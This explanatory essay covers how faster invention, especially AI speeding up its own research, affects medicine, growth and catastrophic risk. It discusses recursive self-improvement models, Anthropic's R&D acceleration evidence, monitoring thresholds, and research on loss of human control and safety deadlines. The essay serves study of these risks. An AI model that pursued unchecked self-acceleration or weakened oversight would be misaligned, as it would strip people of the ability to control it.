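| Existing remedy | 80% | 40% | 32,000 |
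| Perfect remedy, equally hard to deliver | 100% | 40% | 40,000 |
| Existing remedy, better delivered | 80% | 60% | 48,000 |
| Weaker remedy, much easier to deliver | 70% | 80% | 56,000 |

Improving delivery would save more people here because delivery has more room for improvement. Making the remedy perfect could raise the number saved by at most a quarter, while reaching everyone could multiply it by two and a half. Better treatments would matter more for a disease like dementia, where the best drugs do little even for patients who get them. If a treatment prevented only 10 per cent of deaths but reached 90 per cent of patients, full coverage would save 1,000 more people, while doubling its effectiveness would save 9,000 more.

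Inventing a new remedy can sometimes do more than spreading an existing one. Reaching the last tenth of patients, in remote villages or war zones, may cost more per life saved than developing a better drug. Malaria parasites and bacteria also evolve resistance, so doctors need new drugs just to keep saving the people they already reach.

AI advice is a good way to improve delivery only if people lack information, can afford to act on it and have the necessary supplies. If they already know what to do, or the clinic has no staff or medicines, a donor would do better to pay for nurses and medicines. If the remedy is too expensive, fragile or complicated, AI may help more by designing a better one than by giving advice. For example, a vaccine developer could have a design system score candidates on how long they last without refrigeration as well as on how well they protect.

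## Would faster invention matter most inside AI research itself?

Faster invention could matter most inside AI research, because better AI would speed up research in every other field too. In November 2026 an outside assessment found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. But a rough estimate from September suggests that AI research has not yet reached the point where it would keep accelerating without more people or chips. There is also a serious argument that AI will have its largest effects through ordinary work.

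### The feedback argument

The product of AI research is also one of its tools. By contrast, a better way of designing steelworks makes steel cheaper, but cheaper steel does little to help anyone design the next steelworks. AlphaEvolve, which runs on Google's Gemini models, cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, so Gemini helped slightly to produce its own successor. If each such gain made the next one come sooner, the speed of AI research would determine how fast every field that uses AI could advance.

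*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI capable of designing better AI need not cause an "intelligence explosion", because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them. The mathematician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that such an explosion would unquestionably follow from a machine more intelligent than any person, since that machine could design even better machines.

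Their model follows the efficiency of AI algorithms. If training a model of a given standard takes half as much computation as it used to, efficiency has doubled. Three elasticities describe how efficiency feeds back on itself. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1 per cent:

- *s* measures how past gains in efficiency affect the rate of further gains directly. It is well below 1 in most industries, because people find the easy ideas first.
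- *c* measures how much more capable AI becomes when efficiency rises.
- *a* measures how much faster efficiency improves when AI becomes more capable.

Progress accelerates by itself, with the same number of researchers and computers, if

*s* + *a* × *c* > 1.

Suppose *s* is 0.4, *c* is 0.8 and *a* is 1. The sum is 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 10.4 and the sixth takes 6. If AI helps researchers half as much, *a* is 0.5 and the sum falls to 0.8. Each doubling then takes 15 per cent longer than the one before, so the second takes 13.8 months and the sixth takes 24. AI contributes to its own improvement in both cases, but progress speeds up only in the first.

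The sum will probably change soon. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI improves rapidly at one part of the work until the other parts become bottlenecks.

### Is AI research above the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the threshold from past progress. Algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, while research effort, meaning people and computers for experiments, also roughly tripled. To keep up that pace without more people or computers, each tripling of efficiency must make AI useful enough to speed up research as much as tripling research effort would.

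The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability by combining many tests into one score. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the score. Those seven points would triple research effort only if each point raised it by roughly 15 per cent.

Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At that rate, seven more points would multiply research effort by about 1.8 instead of 3, and progress would slow unless companies added people and computers.

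The true figure could be lower, because staff probably overestimate the gain and their work is only one input to research. But an average over 16 points also doesn't show whether the gain per point has risen recently. If the first eight points added 2 per cent each and the last eight added 15 per cent each, the average would be about the same, and AI research would already be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR, where Cunningham works, is a non-profit that measures AI capabilities.

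### What AI companies report about themselves

Anthropic's best-known measure is its R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

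To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation. A model could easily misjudge its own share of the work, and no outsider has repeated the rating. The index also describes how staff do the work, so even an accurate one would not measure how much faster research goes.

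Other measures have similar weaknesses:

| Measure | Change | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code each Anthropic engineer adds per day | About 8 times as many in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Speed-up Claude achieves on a sample of training code | From about 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| How often Claude's choice of next research step beats a person's | From 50% for models released in 2025 to 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic |
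| Daily AI spending by the median OpenAI researcher | From almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August | OpenAI |
| Overall pace of improvement in Anthropic's models | About twice as fast as before October 2025 | METR, using Anthropic's data |

Anthropic itself considers lines of code a poor measure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control*. To compare research choices, the company selected 129 moments when the person's choice had left room for improvement, so the 64 per cent figure does not mean that Claude has better judgement overall. The software developer Willison (2026) reproduces a chart of OpenAI's spending, which shows how much OpenAI's researchers use AI but not what they gain from it.

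Surveys of staff are no more reliable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* warns that well-calibrated answers to such questions are difficult to get. In the trial where early-2025 tools made experienced programmers 19 per cent less productive, the programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible gives outsiders evidence they can check. People had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1 per cent had taken them about 16 hours of work. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they contributed little. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks all the apples it can reach and then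 stops. People have worked on the contest for years and few easy improvements are left, so the result may understate what AI could add to a newer problem.

### Has the pace doubled?

Anthropic has committed to stronger security and monitoring once AI dramatically accelerates its research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company's policy defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. The definition is also met if Anthropic expects such progress.

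In August Anthropic thought it had not reached this point. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic again reported no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. However, the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

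METR reached a higher estimate after spending 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that Anthropic's own index of test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR estimated the speed-up at about 2 times, and possibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributed about 80 per cent of the gain to AI. If that is right, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

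This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but outsiders can check very little of it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details could show other companies how to go faster.

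The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, on which AI may improve unusually fast. Progress may also have been slow in the period METR used for comparison. The scores of three unreleased models matter a great deal too. Without them, thezvi notes, one could still argue that progress jumped once in spring 2026, with no lasting change of pace.

In the system card for its newest model, dated 9 November, Anthropic concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company declared the threshold met in a filing on 10 November, based on what it expects from future models and not on what it has observed from current ones.

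Anthropic's threshold also differs from the one in the equation. AI could meet it by doubling the pace of research once and holding it there, even if *s* + *a* × *c* stayed below 1. The company also kept adding computers during the year, while the equation assumes a fixed number. METR concluded that this growth did not explain the acceleration, but it still contributed to the progress. Better evidence of self-sustaining acceleration would be a series of models, developed without additional computers, in which each model sped up work on the next by more than its predecessor had.

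Some employees said in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. A twofold gain for the whole company fits the pattern on GitHub, where programmers wrote far more code but released only a little more software. One reason for the gap, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), is that human attention now limits what agents can achieve, since even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

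### Computers, chips and electricity

AI research doesn't have to wait for patients or growing seasons, but researchers usually test an idea by training a model, which takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. A million AI systems doing research would have to share the same computers, and running them would also take computing power. Nobody knows how far better thinking can replace experiments, and the main attempt to measure it was inconclusive. An older talk, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, argues that many improvements made after training depend more on clever ideas than on large experiments. These improvements could come much faster even if the number of computers stayed the same.

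Some algorithms are useful only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a model's capability is its training computation *T* multiplied by the smaller of *T* and the efficiency of its algorithms, *A*. If *T* is 10 and *A* is 100, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Raising *A* to 1,000 changes nothing, while doubling *T* raises capability to 400. The real relationship is surely less extreme, but one study found that algorithms had improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models and only 1.5 for small ones. Researchers may have found methods that suit large models simply because their computers kept growing. If so, they could look for different methods when that growth stopped.

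More computers require more chips, and AI can speed up only part of chipmaking. Tools such as AlphaChip may shorten the design stage, but a silicon wafer spends about three months in the factory, and an advanced factory takes years to build. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Researchers therefore wait many months for a better chip design to reach a working data centre, but they can use a better algorithm in their next experiment.

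These limits have not yet stopped growth. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. But spending cannot grow fast enough to sustain that pace for long. If companies spent $1 trillion on AI computers in one year and tripled their spending every year after that, it would exceed the world's economic output within five years. For such growth to continue, chips would have to become much cheaper or AI would have to make the world much richer.

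Data centres also need electricity and local consent. Developers cancelled at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Companies may choose to slow down as well. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research more capable ones. Outsiders cannot confirm either step because only Anthropic's own documents record the plans.

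### Research or ordinary work?

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs rather than research. They later helped found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate such jobs, so they now have a stake in the answer.

Their first argument comes from growth accounting, which divides past growth among its sources. They estimate that research and development produced only about 20 per cent of the growth in American output per hour since 1988. About half came from giving each worker more equipment and buildings. The rest came from sources such as better management, learning on the job and the spread of known methods.

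If output per hour grows by 2 per cent a year and research contributes 0.4 points of that, making research 10 per cent more productive would add 0.04 points a year. By comparison, wages make up roughly 60 per cent of national income, so AI that made every worker 10 per cent more productive would raise output by about 6 per cent once firms had adopted it. The gain from research would take 150 years to add as much.

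The other argument is that research needs a wide range of skills. A laboratory scientist also handles equipment, trains colleagues and deals with suppliers. An AI system that could replace the scientist completely could therefore replace many other workers too, and society would feel the effects of that wider automation before those of faster research.

Growth accounting may understate the contribution of research, since companies buy more equipment partly because research has produced better equipment. In their baseline, Jones and Summers attribute all productivity growth, about 1.8 per cent a year, to research. On that assumption, 10 per cent more productive research would add 0.18 percentage points a year to growth and match the 6 per cent gain in about 33 years. The true effect probably lies between this estimate and the one from growth accounting, so ordinary work would still be more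 valuable for the first few decades unless research speeds up by far more than 10 per cent.

The feedback argument suggests that faster invention might matter most inside AI research. Past accounts cannot capture a technology that does research on itself, because there has never been one. They also separate the benefits of research from those of automation, so if AI research produced a system that could do office work, they would count most of the benefit as automation even though it came from research.

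AI can change AI research without doing everything a scientist does, because much of that research consists of writing code and running tests that a computer can score. By contrast, in a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The nature of AI research and the survey results suggest that AI research may change earlier than most other work, contrary to Erdil and Barnett's expectation, but they don't show which change will be worth more.

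The two views are partly compatible, because customers who use AI for ordinary work help pay for the chips that researchers need. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their fuller model. It is slower than the loop through algorithms, because companies have to earn the money and build the data centres. But ordinary work and AI research also compete for the same chips. IFP, an American think tank, proposes that governments encourage companies to move computers and staff from automated AI research to uses such as new applications if that research passes certain risk thresholds. Erdil and Barnett's argument implies that society would lose relatively little from such a shift, while the feedback argument implies that it could delay progress in every field.

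### Medicine, energy and manufacturing

Faster AI research would help other fields only if the improvements carried over. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term. That would favour work that computers can check, such as mathematics, software and perhaps computational chemistry, while messier fields moved slowly.

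In medicine, a narrow acceleration would mostly produce better candidate drugs. In the earlier example of a drug programme, faster discovery cut the total from ten years to seven. If broad automation instead cut testing and approval from six years to four, by finding volunteers and handling paperwork faster, the total would be eight years. With both, it would be five. Broad automation could also help clinics deliver existing medicines.

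If the feedback view is right, better battery materials and reactor designs would arrive within a few years, but demonstration plants would still take as long as usual. On Erdil and Barnett's view, AI's help with the planning, permits and construction that delay those plants would matter more, though construction would require capable robots as well as software. Under either view, AI would increase demand for electricity before it did much to increase supply.

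The views differ most over manufacturing. Faster design alone would leave factories with more good designs than they could build. If AI and robots could do most factory work, including making more robots, output could grow enormously even if no one invented a new product. This would help people who lack things that others already have, such as refrigerators or solar panels, but not patients whose diseases have no treatment.

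## Which inventions would do harm if they came sooner?

An invention is most likely to do harm by coming sooner if people can easily misuse it and the defences against it take years to put in place. Engineered pathogens and tools for breaking into computers fit that description best. There is little evidence so far that AI helps beginners do dangerous biology, but more reason to worry that it could help experts. Economists disagree about whether faster progress in general makes a catastrophe more likely, largely because they disagree about whether staying at today's level of technology would be safe.

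### Why the order matters

European sailors carried smallpox to the Americas centuries before anyone had a vaccine. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks having vaccines first would have prevented huge epidemics. This order seems plausible for smallpox, since Chinese records describe inoculation in 1549 and the practice may be centuries older.

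AI could change the order of inventions even if it sped up every designer equally. Suppose that in 2026 a dangerous invention needs six more years of design. The defence against it needs four years of design, then six years of testing, production and installation. The attacker has no trials to run, so the world is exposed from the day the dangerous design is ready until the defence is in place:

| What AI speeds up | Dangerous invention ready | Defence in place | Years exposed |
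|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2032 | 2036 | 4 |
| Every step, twofold | 2029 | 2031 | 2 |
| All design work, twofold | 2029 | 2034 | 5 |
| Design of the defence only, twofold | 2032 | 2034 | 2 |

Speeding up all design work makes the world less safe in this example, because more of the defender's work comes after the design stage.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a general strategy for such cases, differential technological development, in *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper. It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. Sandberg divides these protective technologies into three kinds. Safety technologies make a risky technology less harmful, defensive technologies limit the damage it does, and substitutes make it unnecessary. For a coal-fired power station, these might be carbon capture, flood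 barriers and solar panels.

Bostrom also conjectured that unless science effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide. If he is right, a ban can only delay a dangerous invention, but a delay is enough if people develop a defence in the meantime.

### Can anyone tell them apart, or steer them?

Many inventions both protect and endanger people. A program that finds flaws in software helps the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them. Bostrom listed information technology and surveillance among the technologies to pursue vigorously, partly because they help governments enforce rules. But information technology includes AI, and surveillance also helps dictators. A defence may also come from the dangerous technology, as messenger-RNA vaccines came from the ability to read and write genetic code.

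Sandberg cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which people rarely understand a technology's effects when they are most able to change its course.

Attempts to hold technologies back have a mixed record. Countries agreed in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers, before any army had used them in battle. Control of nuclear materials has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. But the American government failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s, because anyone could copy the code. Sandberg concludes that bans work best when a technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it and one authority can decide. They tend to fail when people can develop it cheaply and out of sight. By that standard, governments could control the training of the largest AI models, which takes enormous data centres, much more easily than the use of a model anyone can download.

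*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes a broader objection from the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that banning technology was "contrary to the whole ethos of the industrial age" and that invention could hardly be separated from the science behind it. The paper argues in response that funders can redirect science towards safety without slowing it, and that doing so for even a few years could be valuable if very powerful AI is close.

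That reply works well for defences that are useful against many threats. A government does not have to predict the next dangerous pathogen to know it would want early detection. The objection is much stronger against plans to slow particular lines of research, which require someone to recognise the danger in advance and persuade rivals to hold back too.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

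In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles I. Jones asks how large a risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster economic growth. In his main example, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction, a figure he chose purely for illustration.

Usual estimates put the value of a year of an American's life at about $250,000, or roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. Suppose another year of AI carries a 1 per cent risk of death and raises consumption by 10 per cent. The expected loss is then worth 6 per cent of a year's consumption (1 per cent × 6), which is less than the gain, so society should go ahead. But as people get richer, extra goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected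 loss then equals the gain.

How soon that happens depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is 2, a year of life is worth 7*c* − 1 times a year's consumption, where *c* is consumption relative to today. That value reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, or about 1.57. At 10 per cent growth, this takes about 4.5 years, and the total risk of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.01 × 4.5), or about 4 per cent.

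The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If *γ* is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three risk of extinction for the chance to become 55 times as rich. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the loss in the first year is already 12 per cent, so society should not start.

Jones also considers a one-time gamble, taken when society adopts the AI. With *γ* at 2, faster growth justifies a risk of up to 4.9 per cent, and even infinite consumption justifies only 7.1 per cent. But if the AI also halves the ordinary death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 29 per cent, because the AI would then save lives as well as endanger them. This makes medicine the best argument for taking risks with AI, but it relies on the very demanding assumption that life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years.

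The calculation treats a 10 per cent risk that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would disagree, because only extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Jones also notes that waiting may be better if safety research can lower the risk, a possibility his model leaves out.

### Could faster progress be safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that people who worry about long-term survival should usually welcome faster progress. They start from dangers that already exist, such as nuclear weapons. Suppose the world faces a 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe each year until new technology ends the danger in 50 years. The total risk is about 9.5 per cent (1 − 0.998⁵⁰). If all progress were twice as fast, the dangerous period would last 25 years and the total risk would be about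 4.9 per cent. If progress stopped, the yearly risk would continue for ever and a catastrophe would eventually be almost certain.

Wealth strengthens the argument because richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety, so risk may first rise with technology and then fall. In one simulation with illustrative parameters, the world today has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely, and suddenly gaining ten years of progress raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

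Jones assumes that a society that stops developing AI is safe, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that existing technology already threatens it. In Jones's model, the danger comes from developing AI further, as in Russian roulette. Playing faster does not change the odds of surviving a given number of rounds, so the only way to reduce the risk is to stop after fewer rounds. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, the danger comes from living with a technology, so moving past it quickly reduces the risk. They accept that when development itself is the danger, faster progress could raise or lower the total risk. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero if any risky technology already exists.

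Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result also holds only if progress speeds up evenly and governments respond sensibly. In one of their examples, safety measures improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast technology advances, and faster technology can turn a fair chance of survival into certain catastrophe. AI that speeds up design but not trials, factories or legislation looks more like that example than like balanced progress. They also say that favouring vaccines over tools for engineering pathogens may reduce the risk of pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research, which amounts to differential development.

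Rivalry is another difficulty. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that countries will build dangerous weapons however rich they become, because they fear being conquered. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that the risk from an AI race depends on market structure and institutions as well as on the technology.

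Slowing down helps only if people learn something useful in the time they gain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company during the 18 months in which its systems would go from automating all programming to outperforming top experts at almost everything. In the model, the danger of the final system is about 57 times the permitted limit, so safety research has to halve it nearly six times. With every computer used for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. If the company may finish no more than a year late, it has 30 months, so no plan can meet both the limit and the deadline unless safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes (17 ÷ 30).

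In this model, the delay is very valuable if safety research is productive enough. The company first uses all its computers for safety research, then develops its systems at the original pace. By then it has more computers, so development needs a smaller share of them and safety research can continue. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for this plan, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' service. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

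### Beginners and experts

AI could help a beginner misuse biology by explaining what specialists already know, or help an expert do so by proposing something new. Assessing these two risks requires different evidence.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the first. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks resembling work that could be misused. Everyone could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading language models from mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

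So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times it. Hong and colleagues later added an analysis pooling all the tasks, which suggests that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. But even if AI had made people 2.6 times as likely to succeed, more than four in five would have been unable to finish.

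The models had done very well on written biology tests, so the result suggests that such tests are a poor guide to what a beginner can do in the lab. Much of the skill is tacit, like that of the riveters in Vincenti's aircraft factories. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

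Developers are more worried about newer models. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both are Anthropic's judgements about its own product, and there seems to be no published laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 models.

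Well-resourced groups can hire people with the practical skills that the beginners lacked, so the trial provides little evidence about them. They would still have to make and test a new design, which takes time, but they would not need a regulator's approval. Defences designed to detect known threats would also work less well against a new one, which is a reason to favour defences that work against many threats.

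### Defences worth bringing forward

AI could speed up the invention of most defences, but all of them also depend on slower work:

| Defence | What AI could bring forward | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines and drugs | Choosing a design | Trials, manufacturing and reaching patients |
| Pathogen detection | Recognising unfamiliar organisms in samples | Setting up sampling and laboratories in many countries |
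| Cleaner indoor air | Better filters and germ-killing lamps | Fitting them in millions of buildings |
| Secure software | Finding flaws, then writing and checking repairs | Persuading users to install updates and replacing old equipment |

Faster design alone would save little time on vaccines like those against COVID-19, since Moderna settled on its design within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. An invention that made vaccines easier to manufacture, or a vaccine that worked against a whole family of viruses and could go through trials before an outbreak, would save much more time.

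Detection systems take years to set up but can then guard against many dangers at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that monitoring wastewater reduces the risk from every relevant experiment, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. In 2002, Bostrom recommended monitoring epidemics better, stockpiling antidotes and rehearsing quarantines, and pointed out that these measures also help against ordinary outbreaks. They would therefore be worth having even if nobody ever released an engineered pathogen.

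Software is the quickest area to defend, and there, who gets a tool first matters more than when someone invents it. Suppose an AI system finds a serious flaw, engineers need 30 days to repair it, and users take another 60 to install the repair. If attackers get the same system on the same day, they have up to 90 days to exploit the flaw. If the engineers get the system three months earlier, most users are safe before the attackers start. Machines that owners rarely update, such as old hospital scanners and factory controllers, remain exposed, and replacing them can take many years.
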